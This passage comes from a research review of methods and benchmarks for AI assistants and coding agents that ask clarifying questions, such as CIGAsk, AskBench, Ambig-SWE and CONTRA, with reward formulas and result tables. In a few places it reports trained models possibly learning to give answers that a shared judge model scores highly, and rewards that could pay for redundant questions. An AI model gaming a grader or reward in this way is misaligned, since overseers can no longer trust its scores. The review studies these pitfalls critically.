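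The study with people is more informative. Wu and colleagues recruited 201 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each worked with the original model, the prompted version or CollabLLM, without being told which, and rated it every three exchanges and at the end. Documents written with CollabLLM scored an average of 8.50 out of 10, and 56.9% of its users gave theirs a 9 or 10, against 39.3% with the original model. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher. People also finished 10.4% sooner than with the original model and 15.6% sooner than with the prompted version. Sessions averaged 28.4 minutes, so CollabLLM saved roughly three minutes compared with the original model.

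CollabLLM asks questions and still saves time, which is good evidence that asking doesn't always slow people down. But the study's rules favoured the model. Participants had to complete at least eight exchanges, so nobody could accept a decent first draft and leave, which is when guessing saves the most time. They were told to answer the assistant's questions, and they had already written notes on at least six questions about their topic, so they had answers ready. The prompted version shows that questions alone don't save time. One participant complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over", though a CollabLLM user also had to repeat information.

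Wu and colleagues trained CollabLLM on coding conversations, then tested it on questions about short stories. It asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous questions, up from 16.3% for the original model, and on 27.7% of the clear ones, up from 9.6%. Clear questions are much more common than ambiguous ones in ordinary use. If 22% of questions were ambiguous, about two-thirds of CollabLLM's requests for clarification would be unnecessary.

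### CIGAsk: one reward for the question, another for the timing

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) treats knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask as separate skills. Its training method, CIGAsk, has a reward for each. The main test is PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial reports. One question is "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?", but the table it refers to covers both 2018 and 2019. The user means the end of 2019, when the amount was 73,260. A prompted model asked for more context, learned only that the user wanted the operating loss carryforward, and answered 131,028. The model trained with CIGAsk asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

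The table below compares ways of using the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. F1 measures how much the words of the final answer overlap with those of the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | F1 | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt to answer directly | 0.312 | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt to ask first, then answer | 0.177 | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt to choose at each step | 0.481 | 32.9% | 41.0% |
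| Training on example conversations | 0.581 | 0% | 0% |
| Reward for the final answer only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| Same, plus reward for useful questions | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Same, plus reward for timing instead | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| CIGAsk, with all three rewards | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

Li and colleagues conclude that prompting is insufficient, and for this model it was. With prompting alone, the model never asked, always asked, or asked more often about clear questions than ambiguous ones. Even training on example conversations that included clarifying questions didn't make it ask any. But the conclusion may not extend to stronger models. Herlihy and colleagues got more useful recommendations from GPT-4 with prompting alone when requests in simulated tests were underspecified, with no lasting penalty as the requests became complete.

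The reward for useful questions is called Counterfactual Information Gain. It uses a frozen model, which is a copy that training doesn't change, and compares how likely that copy finds the correct answer with and without the user's reply:

*gain = ln P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − ln P(correct answer | conversation without it)*

Suppose the frozen model gives 73,260 a probability of 40% before the user replies "as of December 31, 2019" and 80% after. The gain is ln 0.8 − ln 0.4 = 0.69. Li and colleagues multiply it by 0.3, so the reward for the question is about 0.21. If the model asks for "more context" and the reply leaves the probability at 40%, the reward is zero. A misleading reply can make the gain negative. The researchers limit the gain to between −0.5 and 2 before multiplying, so that no single question can dominate.

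Unlike INTENT-SIM's entropy score, the gain measures movement towards the correct answer, so a reply that settles an irrelevant detail produces no gain. The copy has to stay frozen because otherwise the model would score its own questions by a standard that shifts as it learns. When Li and colleagues used the current model instead, F1 fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3% of ambiguous queries.

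A model that never asks never receives this reward, so it can't learn from it to start. Li and colleagues therefore add a bonus at the end of the conversation, the Asymmetric Ambiguity Bonus, which depends on whether annotators had labelled the query ambiguous:

| | Model asked | Model did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear query | −0.3 | 0 |

The model attempts each query five times, asking up to three questions per attempt, and training favours the attempts that earned more reward than the others. The reward for a useful question applies to that question alone, so the model can receive it even if the final answer is wrong.

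The results in the table fit these separate roles. The model asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous queries without the bonus. When the information reward was removed instead, the model still asked often, but the F1 of its answers after asking fell from 0.768 to 0.700. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance.

The bonus also favours asking when the model is unsure. Let *p* be the probability that a query is ambiguous. Asking earns 0.3*p* − 0.3(1 − *p*) on average, and not asking earns −0.3*p*. Asking is better whenever *p* is above one-third, even before counting any improvement in the answer. (Training rescales the rewards, so the actual threshold may differ.)

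This could be part of the reason CIGAsk asked about 26.0% of clear queries. About 16% of PACIFIC queries are ambiguous, so among 1,000 queries the model would ask about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, making three in five of its questions unnecessary. With Gemma 2 9B as the starting model, the same rewards led to questions about 81.3% of ambiguous queries and only 3.1% of clear ones, so about one question in six would be unnecessary. The Gemma version is surely the better assistant, but its F1 was slightly lower, at 0.774, because unnecessary questions don't inconvenience the simulated user.

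### Rewarding items on a checklist

*When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) presents AskBench, a test and training method that rewards clarifying questions for what they ask about. A language model removes or blurs some details in a complete question and records them in a checklist. One question describes a 65-year-old man with diabetes, high blood pressure and acute chest pain, and asks for a diagnosis from his ECG. The shortened version is "A patient presents with chest pain. Based on the ECG, what is the diagnosis?" The checklist contains the patient's age, his medical history, the sudden onset and the ECG pattern.

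During training, a judge model compares each reply with the checklist:

| Reply | Reward |
|---|---|
| Answers when it should still be gathering information | −2.0 |
| Asks about nothing on the checklist | −0.8 |
| Asks about some of the items | +0.8 |
| Asks about all of them | +1.0 |
| Correct answer on the last turn | +1.0 |
| Wrong answer on the last turn | −1.0 |
| Still asking on the last turn | −2.0 |

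On shortened questions, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 33.2% correct to 61.5%. It obtained every missing detail before answering in 67.9% of cases, up from 21.4%. The much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro got 56.7% right while obtaining every detail only 12.4% of the time, so many of the details on the checklists can't have been essential. When Zhao and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they also found that some of the removed information wasn't strictly decisive.

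This is the main weakness compared with CIGAsk. Asking for the patient's age earns 0.8, the same as asking for the ECG pattern, even if the ECG settles the diagnosis at any age. CIGAsk would reward the ECG question and give the age question little or nothing. As written, the formula also rewards asking about an item the user has already supplied. On the other hand, a checklist lets a model learn to put all its questions in one message, while CIGAsk's prompt limits the model to one question at a time.

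The training examples all had something missing, so they did little to teach the model when not to ask. On a separate set of clearly specified tasks, the original Qwen model always answered directly, while the trained one did so 62.5% of the time. A second version, trained on questions with false premises, did so 50% of the time. (The published shares are all multiples of one-eighth, so there may have been only eight such tasks.) In the false-premise test, the second version asked at least one redundant question in 46.3% of conversations. Zhao and colleagues regard these rates as secondary efficiency measures that developers can tune, but for someone who has already given a complete request, unnecessary questions are the most noticeable result of the training.

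Some of the gains also look implausibly large. The model's score on ordinary medical exam questions, with nothing missing, rose from 65.3% to 93.6%, and the false-premise version reached 99.2%, above Gemini's 94.3%. Practice in asking questions shouldn't teach a small model that much medicine. The same judge model supplied the training rewards and marked the tests, so the trained models may partly have learned to give answers it scores highly. Two other judges almost always agreed with it on 50 of the shortened-question conversations, which makes the shortened-question result more credible.

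### People who don't answer

The simulated users in these experiments are unusually helpful. In AskBench, the simulated user has the missing facts and reveals whichever ones the model asks about. The one in CIGAsk replies in under 20 words and asks the assistant to be specific if a question is vague, which at least makes vague questions worthless in training. The one in CollabLLM makes spelling mistakes and starts with incomplete demands, but it is instructed to supply details on request.

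Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks, and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulators gave complete information early and showed little real uncertainty. When the agent made a mistake, they tended to change course quietly, whereas people objected. This made the tasks easier, and agents succeeded more often with simulators than with people. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) adds that simulated users are less likely to leave than real ones, so a model trained with them has little chance to learn that too many questions drive people away.

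Li and colleagues simulated a less reliable user by replacing GPT-4o with a much smaller model. When the assistant asked "Which period?" and the intended period was the first to the second quarter, the small model answered "Fiscal Year 2019". Its reply matched the user's intention in only one of eight cases checked. CIGAsk trained with this user asked a clarifying question on 46.2% of ambiguous queries, down from 87.3% with GPT-4o. The drop was sensible, because a question is less useful when the reply is likely to be wrong. A model trained with perfect respondents will therefore ask real users more often than their replies justify.

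Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test with people in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. They trained copies of one small assistant with different simulated users and asked 283 people to compare the results. Training with a language model that had only been told to act as a user made no measurable difference, as people preferred the trained assistant to the untrained one 50.6% of the time. They preferred the trained assistant 58.1% of the time when the simulator had been trained on real users' messages. In a separate automated test, the simulator trained on real messages helped most with creative writing, role play and editing, and made no clear difference to maths or code.

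Suh and colleagues rewarded good conversation in general and didn't study clarifying questions separately. CollabLLM also used a role-playing model, and people still preferred the result, so such training can work. But the gap was widest in open-ended writing, where there is the most to learn from asking a clarifying question.

### Who decides what is ambiguous?

CIGAsk's bonus requires a label for every training query, and annotators disagree on these labels. Zhang and colleagues compared two sets of annotations for the same questions. For "Who is singing in the background of Gold Digger?", the first set lists both Ray Charles and Jamie Foxx, while the second marks the question as unambiguous and lists only Foxx. Another question asks when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the second set marks it as ambiguous because the answer could be 29 August 1949 or 7:00 a.m. A model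 would earn the bonus for asking "Do you want the date or the time of day?", which most users would find ridiculous.

A fixed label also can't reflect who is asking. "Football" may be ambiguous in a dataset, but its meaning is clear when the user has spent ten minutes discussing the NFL. Li and colleagues warn that their model may treat groups of users unevenly if some groups phrase things differently from the annotators. They suggest estimating ambiguity from how much a model's own answers vary, which would avoid the labels but bring back the problem that answers also vary when the model lacks the relevant facts.

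Zhang and colleagues' method and CollabLLM need no ambiguity labels, because they score a question by what happens afterwards. But they still depend on the dataset for the possible intentions. If the dataset doesn't include the golf champion as an answer to "Who won the US Open?", training won't include a simulated user who is asking about golf.

### Putting a price on each question

Only CollabLLM penalizes the length of a conversation, and it also rewards interactivity. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) tests models with an explicit penalty for every turn. K2-Think V2 succeeded fairly often but scored strongly negative because it took too many turns. GPT-4.1, which almost never asked clarifying questions in Su and Cardie's test, came close to the best possible score.

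Training can also make a model stop asking questions too early. In *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026), models ask questions to work out what an ambiguous phrase refers to, and each case requires a known number of questions. A model trained on examples stopped after the right number in 89.1% of cases that required two questions and 66.7% of those that required three. After further training with ArCHer, a reinforcement-learning method, those figures fell to 64.7% and 34.2%. The model's average reward hardly changed, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

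How heavily to penalize questions depends on the user and the task. A person dictating a shopping list will tolerate fewer questions than one commissioning a report, and a reward fixed during training can't suit both. Li and colleagues compare CIGAsk with SGP, a method with an adjustable penalty for asking. SGP asked clarifying questions on only 42.9% of ambiguous PACIFIC queries, about half CIGAsk's rate with the same Gemma model, but a developer can change how readily it asks without retraining it.

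## Coding agents given incomplete instructions

Software is a good setting for measuring how much clarifying questions help, because automated tests show whether the finished program does what the user wanted. A wrong guess can also waste a lot of work. A coding agent edits project files and runs commands, sometimes for an hour or more, and everything it writes after a wrong guess may depend on that guess. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test built around long coding sessions, cites evidence that most real sessions open with a brief, incomplete or vague request.

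*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) started from 500 real issues, or problem reports, from 12 open-source Python projects. Human annotators had already checked that these issues contained enough information to solve them. GPT-4o then shortened each one, with instructions to convey the general problem but leave out the details an agent would need. For example, one shortened issue reports that a method fails when it receives byte strings (raw data), although a similar method accepts them, but it doesn't name the failing method.

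The agents worked under three conditions:

| Condition | What the agent received | Could it ask questions? |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The original issue | No |
| Hidden | The shortened issue | No |
| Interaction | The shortened issue | Yes, to a simulated user |

GPT-4o also simulated the user. It had the full issue and replied "I don't have that information" if the issue didn't contain the answer. In the byte-string case, Claude Sonnet 4 asked which method failed and was told that it was `Header.fromstring`. On another issue, Llama 3.1 70B asked about known workarounds and got no new information.

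Asking questions raised the share of issues solved by up to 74% in relative terms. For example, an agent that solved 20% of the shortened issues without asking and 34.8% after asking would show a 74% gain, or 14.8 percentage points. Vijayvargiya and colleagues also compare each agent with its own score on the full issues. When allowed to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of that score, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Haiku 3.5 about 80%, DeepSeek-V2 59% and Llama 54%.

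Claude Sonnet 4 was more successful when it asked questions, but it took an average of 75 steps per issue, compared with 65 when it didn't ask. The comparison is a little rough, because the researchers ran the model without questions on only 100 of the shortened issues. Running the full set would have been too expensive, because the model explored so much code and tried so many solutions.

### Compulsory questions and a well-informed user

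In the main test, the prompt told the agent that the user had hidden details and required it to ask for them in no more than three exchanges. Qwen 3 Coder often skipped the questions anyway, so the researchers gave it a separate phase in which it could write only questions. The results therefore measure how much questions help once an agent asks them, not how much they would help in ordinary use, because without such instructions the models almost never asked, even when the issue was badly incomplete.

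In a separate test, agents could choose whether to ask questions. Each agent received either a full issue or a shortened one, along with one of three instructions that varied in how strongly they encouraged questions. Asking about a shortened issue or starting work on a full one without asking counted as correct, so an agent that never asked would score 50%.

| Model and encouragement | Accuracy | Asked about full issues | Failed to ask about shortened ones |
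|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, neutral | 74% | 8% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, strong | 89% | 3% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, moderate | 84% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, strong | 76% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, any | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The best two results, 89% and 84%, come from different instructions. Strong encouragement worked well for Claude Sonnet 4 but made Claude Sonnet 3.5 ask about too many issues that were already complete, so a developer would have to find the right wording for each model. Real requests are probably harder to judge. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that naturally incomplete issues contain more code, error messages and other technical detail than the shortened issues in their study, which makes it less obvious that something is missing.

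The simulated user also knew which files needed changing, which many people who report bugs would not. This mattered little for the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 4. It obtained file locations in only 12% of issues, and solved 67% of those and 61% of the rest. Even if the locations caused that whole difference, they would add less than one percentage point to its overall score. DeepSeek-V2 obtained locations in 31% of issues and solved 13% of those and 5% of the rest, so the locations could account for more than a third of its successes.

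The Claude Sonnet models usually explored the code first and then asked about what they couldn't find there. Claude Sonnet 4 asked roughly four questions per issue, while Qwen 3 Coder asked six, some of which it could have answered from the code. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a later test in which agents work for a simulated client, also instructs agents to inspect the job, the existing code and the attachments first, then raise one decision at a time rather than send a general questionnaire.

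### Newer models and larger jobs

All the models in *Ambig-SWE* are now several generations old. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, July 2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. It used 419 short programming problems, each with one to three details deleted. One problem says "Output the square of A + B", which could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. At each turn, the model either asked one question or submitted its program.

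Most models asked too few questions. The problems required about 1.65 questions on average, but GPT-5 asked 0.70 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29. GPT-5 solved 52.5% of the complete problems and 41.1% of the shortened ones. When a problem lacked two details, every model asked about both at most 8% of the time. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned at length before replying, it asked slightly fewer questions and solved 34.3% of the shortened problems, down from 38.2%.

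Some of these failures weren't caused by missing information. In one problem, the program had to find the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. Fang and colleagues deleted an example that showed ABC becoming ABCBA, and a model then wrote a program that produces ABCCBA. But the instructions still asked for the shortest palindrome, so the program was wrong, and a good programmer wouldn't have needed to ask a clarifying question.

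Larger projects leave many more details to settle. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (October 2026), Chen, Zhong and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-235B on 341 games, small apps and websites. Each task began with a request of about ten words, while a hidden document listed an average of 193 requirements. The model could question a simulated user for up to 20 rounds before writing its own requirements document, which scored 1 for each hidden requirement it included, 0 for each it left out and −1 for each it contradicted. Asking questions raised the six models' average score per requirement from 0.21 to 0.49.

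GPT-5.6-Sol then wrote the software, using OpenAI's coding agent Codex. These are the scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Task | From the request alone | From requirements written without asking | From requirements written after asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Small apps | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Websites | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The results in the middle column support letting an agent act on assumptions. Writing the assumptions down as a plan improved every score without any help from the user, and produced more than half of the total gain for games. Asking the user questions still added a lot, especially for small apps.

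Clarifying questions would probably help real users less than they helped in these tests. An agent can't guess 193 requirements from a ten-word instruction, and it earns little credit for a good game with a different design. A language model also reconstructed the hidden documents from material that included the tests' scoring criteria, so the simulated user's answers could reveal what the tests would check.

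Gemini 3.1 Pro asked the most productive questions, with a third uncovering at least one requirement, compared with a fifth of GPT-5.6-Sol's. But GPT-5.6-Sol wrote the best requirements documents, which scored 0.73 compared with 0.36 for Gemini's. Gemini usually stopped after two or three rounds, before the easy discoveries ran out, which kept its success rate per question high. GPT-5.6-Sol also wrote the best documents when the models asked no questions, so much of its lead came from better guesses.

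### When the answers don't reach the code

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, July 2026) tested how well agents could build 480 software projects from scratch in 12 programming languages. The models were Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.5. The agent received a short product request and could ask up to 16 questions, which a simulated user answered from prepared records. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, but its projects passed only 38.2% of the test cases. GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements than Opus (73.7% against 69.6%) but passed slightly fewer test cases (37.2%).

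More answers don't always produce better software. In experiments on 50 smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of cases when allowed 8 questions and 37.4% when allowed 16. When allowed 24, it uncovered even more requirements but passed only 34.4%. Peng and colleagues suggest that the extra questions increasingly returned redundant information, which the agent then had to fit into the project.

Example tests helped far more. When the researchers put some in the agent's workspace as files it could run, its score rose from 37.4% to 61.8%. The agent could have obtained the same examples by asking, and it uncovered slightly fewer requirements than before, but now it could check its code against the examples as it worked. On jobs of this size, an agent can ask a sensible question, get a correct answer and still fail to use it in the finished program, which wastes the time the user spent replying.

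### Rewarding questions that users can answer

*Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, April 2026), which shares two authors with *Ambig-SWE*, also examines which questions to ask. The researchers removed different kinds of information from issues and estimated how much each kind contributed to success. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages an item's contribution over its combinations with the others. Error information, such as the message a program prints when it crashes, contributed most, followed by details of how to implement the fix. The uncertainty ranges overlapped, so this order is tentative.

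They then trained CLARITI, a model with eight billion parameters that writes the questions while a separate agent writes the code. Rewarding it for each issue the agent solved would have been the obvious approach, but running the agent for every set of questions would take too much computing. The reward is instead the average of four scores:

*reward = ¼ × (new + specific + answerable + relevant)*

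"New" is the share of questions that the shortened issue doesn't already answer. "Specific" is the share that are neither repetitive nor general enough to suit any issue. "Answerable" is the share whose answers appear in the full issue. "Relevant" gives more credit to questions about the kinds of information that contributed most to success. A set of questions that falls below the minimum on any score earns nothing. The order matters because anything in the shortened issue is also in the full one, so without the check for new questions, the model could earn credit by asking for facts it already had.

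The results on 250 shortened issues were:

| Source of the questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| CLARITI, trained without the "answerable" score | 24.4% | 2.5 |
| No questions, but the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI solved only three more issues than GPT-5, so its main advantage is achieving about the same success with two fewer questions per issue. Its score is 88% of the score achieved with the full issues. But the agent could solve 22.4% of the shortened issues without asking anything, so CLARITI recovered only three-quarters of the loss caused by shortening them. The 89% for Claude Sonnet 4 in *Ambig-SWE* overstates the recovery in a similar way.

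One issue concerned unwanted spaces in PDFs made with Sphinx, a documentation tool. CLARITI generated requests for screenshots of the right and wrong output, the software versions and an example that reproduced the fault. One of GPT-5's questions was whether the spaces came from explicit characters or from "TeX glue", a typesetting detail most users have never heard of. Training without the "answerable" score removed most of CLARITI's benefit, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues conclude that useless questions clutter the information the agent works from.

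Even so, the full issue contained answers to only about 37% of CLARITI's questions and almost the same share of GPT-5's. Real users might be able to answer more in some cases, since they can take a new screenshot or run a command, whereas the simulated user has only the text of the issue.

### CONTRA: does the answer change the program?

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method for choosing questions that requires no training. The method asks a question only if different answers would make the program behave differently. Much of the team also worked on *ClarifyCodeBench*.

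Suppose a user wants a function that rounds a price to the nearest pound. The model considers asking what should happen to prices that end in exactly 50p. It thinks of two reasonable answers, which are to round them up or to round them to the nearest even number, as Python's built-in function does. It then writes a version for each:

```python
import math

def round_half_up(price):
    return math.floor(price + 0.5)

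def round_half_even(price):
    return round(price)
```

Next, it runs both versions on the same prices:

| Price | Halves rounded up | Halves rounded to even |
|---|---|---|
| £2.40 | £2 | £2 |
| £3.50 | £4 | £4 |
| £2.50 | £3 | £2 |

The results differ for £2.50, so the question about 50p is worth considering. A question about which software library to use would fail this check if every price came out the same with either library. But the check depends on which prices the model tries. If it had tried only £2.40 and £3.50, it would have wrongly discarded the question about 50p.

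CONTRA therefore uses at least seven inputs. It writes three programs for each answer and counts a result only if at least two of the three agree, so that a bug in one program can't make a pointless question look important. Before running anything, it discards questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. It asks up to five of the remaining questions, one at a time, and after each reply it checks whether the others are still needed.

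This test is stricter than looking for disagreement among a model's answers, because CONTRA links each difference to a particular question. But it doesn't estimate how likely each answer to that question is or how much a wrong guess would matter. The 50p question passes the test whether the function estimates one shopping bill or rounds a million invoices, while the value-of-information rule would distinguish between those cases.

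Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA on *ClarifyCodeBench* with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.5's questions covered 15.1% of the missing details with an ordinary prompt and 36.7% with CONTRA, and half of its questions were still on target. But the programs hardly improved. The share of shortened problems solved rose from 62.5% to 64.6% for GPT-5.5 and from 56.1% to 57.3% for Gemini.

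GPT-5.5 therefore gained about two points from asking more than twice as many useful questions. The models may often guess the usual meaning correctly without asking. They may also have seen the original problems during training, since these are public. If good guessing is the main reason for the small gain, an agent can usually start small, conventional tasks like these without asking questions first.

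The researchers also built a plugin for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that follows this approach. It lets the agent finish, then lists the choices the agent made without consulting the user. In one demonstration, the agent was asked to add support for the Brotli compression format to a Python library. The agent enabled every format that an underlying component could detect, including zstd, which nobody had mentioned. The plugin reported this choice and supplied a test showing how the alternative would behave.

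Across 40 tasks, Claude Code fully explained 2 of the 70 choices it reported without the plugin, and 31 of 67 with it. A full explanation covered what the request left open, what Claude Code had done and what else it could have done. Full explanations make assumptions much easier to correct if developers read the reports, but the evaluation didn't test whether they do.

### What a simulated user cannot show

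None of these experiments had real users answering the agent's questions. The simulated user in *Ambig-SWE* just answers the questions, however many each message contains. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 real coding sessions, in which people interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and objected to its output in 45.7%.

To make their simulated users more realistic, Chen and colleagues drew on *SWE-chat* to create an expert with a stable goal, a vague user and one who changes their mind. The models' requirements documents scored an average of 0.61 with the expert, 0.43 with the vague user and 0.44 with the one who changed their mind. GPT-5.6-Sol usually finished with the expert after two or three rounds but questioned the vague user for 14 or 15, far longer than many real people would stay.

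The simulated vague user also has a complete list of requirements but describes them loosely, so a persistent model can extract them a few at a time. That wouldn't work with a real person who hasn't decided yet. The simulated changes of mind are similarly limited, because the researchers compare the final document with the same fixed list whichever user the model spoke to. A real client may see the first version and want something that wasn't on the list. The researchers also give the three users equal weight, although Baumann and colleagues found that people changed their minds in only about 5% to 8% of sessions. The average may exaggerate how often people change their minds, even if it understates how hard those changes are to handle.

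Simulated users also can't reliably judge whether questions were annoying. Zhou and colleagues had people and models rate the same customer-service conversations, including the number of questions and the effort of answering them. The models' ratings were consistently more positive than people's, with GPT-5.1's overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, found that simulated users were also politer than real ones and asked more questions themselves. They were particularly poor substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the mismatch grew with age. An agent tuned on simulated users could therefore ask questions that suit some people much better than others, and its test scores would not show this.

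## Questions and choices before a document or an image is made

Programmers can test whether code works, but no test can show whether a wedding speech or a poster is what the user wanted, so researchers usually have to ask people whether the result is good. People often discover what they want only when they see a version of it, so a clarifying question about creative work may have to help them form a preference as well as report one.

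*Better Results Through Ambiguity Resolution*, by Tix and Binsted, describes a pilot study of clarifying questions at the University of Hawaii. Eight people used a document generator built on GPT-3.5, and several asked to use it again, for a total of 14 sessions. In each session, the participant typed a one- or two-sentence request for a short document, such as a letter, a CV or a haiku. The generator asked three questions and then wrote two documents, one from the request alone and one from the request plus the answers. Participants saw the two in random order and rated each from 1 to 5.

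| Average rating | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to what they had hoped for | 4.08 | 4.46 |
| Usefulness | 3.69 | 3.77 |
| Overall quality | 4.31 | 4.31 |

About half preferred the document written without questions. The closeness ratings differed by about five points in total across all the sessions, which is far too little to support a conclusion.

People didn't seem to mind the questions. Their average agreement that they would answer follow-up questions if this led to better results was 4.69 out of 5. The published score for annoyance is 0.54, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1, but it presumably means that hardly anyone was annoyed. However, a researcher watched every session, and people may be more patient with a machine when its maker is present.

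Tix and Binsted suggest, plausibly, that the result was weak because the documents based on answers often copied those answers word for word and added little, while the bare requests produced ideas that sometimes surprised and pleased people. Some questions were also pointless. Participants saw no benefit in giving their name, for example, when the other document left a gap marked "[your name]". They valued questions that made them think of something new, but that originality didn't carry over into the finished text.

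Tix and Binsted made up a sample session for the paper, and it shows a cruder failure. A teacher requests a lesson plan on Apollo 11 and, in reply to the first question, says that the class lasts one hour, but the activities in the finished plan add up to 65 minutes. Current models are much better at using what people tell them, so the pilot is weak evidence against asking clarifying questions. In the larger CollabLLM study, people rated their documents higher when they wrote them with a model trained to ask.

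### An image agent that shows its guesses

A short prompt leaves even more open in a picture than in a letter, because the image generator has to choose every colour and object. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (Hahn, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) describes agents built at Google DeepMind that record their guesses in a "belief graph". The graph lists the objects in the planned picture, the relations between them and the likely attributes of each, with probabilities. The user can answer the agent's questions or edit the graph directly.

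One example is a cartoon of a rabbit chasing a dog. The graph has an entry for the rabbit, with a yes/no box for whether it should be in the picture and four attributes, each with the agent's best guess. To choose a question, the agent multiplies its uncertainty about each attribute by the attribute's importance. The probabilities below are from the example, but the importance weights are invented to show the arithmetic. Uncertainty is measured as entropy in bits, assuming each attribute has only one alternative to the best guess.

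| Attribute | Best guess | Probability | Uncertainty | Importance | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | White | 61% | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0.87 |
| Size | Big | 52% | 1.00 | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Coat | Yes | 85% | 0.61 | 0.2 | 0.12 |
| Origin | Europe | 81% | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 |

The agent is least sure about the size but asks about the colour, because a wrong colour would spoil more pictures. If the user says "brown", the uncertainty about colour drops to zero, the agent adds "brown" to the prompt, and size becomes the next question. The agent will probably never ask where the rabbit comes from. A user who cares can still find "Europe" in the graph and change it, so the graph also lists the agent's assumptions.

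In the automatic tests, a simulated user who knew the intended picture answered the questions. Hahn and colleagues report at least twice the VQAScore of ordinary one-step generation. This score is the probability that a vision model outputs "yes" when asked whether the picture shows what the text describes. The gain depends heavily on the set-up, however. A later study used the same measure on DesignBench, Hahn and colleagues' set of 30 scenes, and found that the starting prompts already scored 0.89 and asking questions raised this only to 0.90.

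The human evidence mostly concerns whether people like the idea. At least 90% of the 143 survey participants found the agents and their graphs helpful, but they judged descriptions of the features without using them. Hahn and colleagues also compared three agents, and the one that mechanically applied the rule and offered multiple-choice answers did worst. Letting the language model choose what to ask seems to have worked better than applying the rule.

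### Fewer and longer questions

People used the assistant studied in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (October 2026). The researchers hid up to 15 details from each of a set of very detailed photograph descriptions, then trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to question a simulated user about them. The model was rewarded for the share of hidden details that its final description contained. When the user answered every question, the trained model recovered 78% of the hidden details and the untrained model recovered 28%. Without questions, both recovered about 14%, so the training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

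The researchers then recruited 76 people for 456 rounds. In each round, the participant looked at a photograph, wrote a prompt to reproduce it and answered as many questions as they liked, up to 15. Half the rounds used the trained model.

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in the whole exchange | 195 | 267 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
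| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

People answered fewer questions, wrote more in reply to each and finished a minute and a half sooner. The pictures also improved more, though both gains are small on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. The researchers also trained a version on impatient simulated users. They expected it to ask its most valuable questions first, but it did no better with such users than the version trained on patient ones.

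This is the best evidence that good questions can save time when someone wants an image. But participants could look at the target photograph throughout, so they didn't have to discover or decide what they wanted, as someone who wants "a nice picture for the hallway" would.

### Asking, or helping people write more

If extra detail produces better results, perhaps the system should help people write a fuller request instead of asking questions. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared the two approaches on summaries, explanations, travel plans and code, using ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Raw prompts were short and basic, checklist prompts added a role or rules, some context and an answer format, and a third kind told the model to ask three short questions before starting. Each kind had 24 trials, scored out of 8 for completion, correctness, compliance with the request and clarity.

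| Prompt | Average score | Average exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 5.67 | 1.00 |
| Inviting questions | 6.67 | 1.96 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 |

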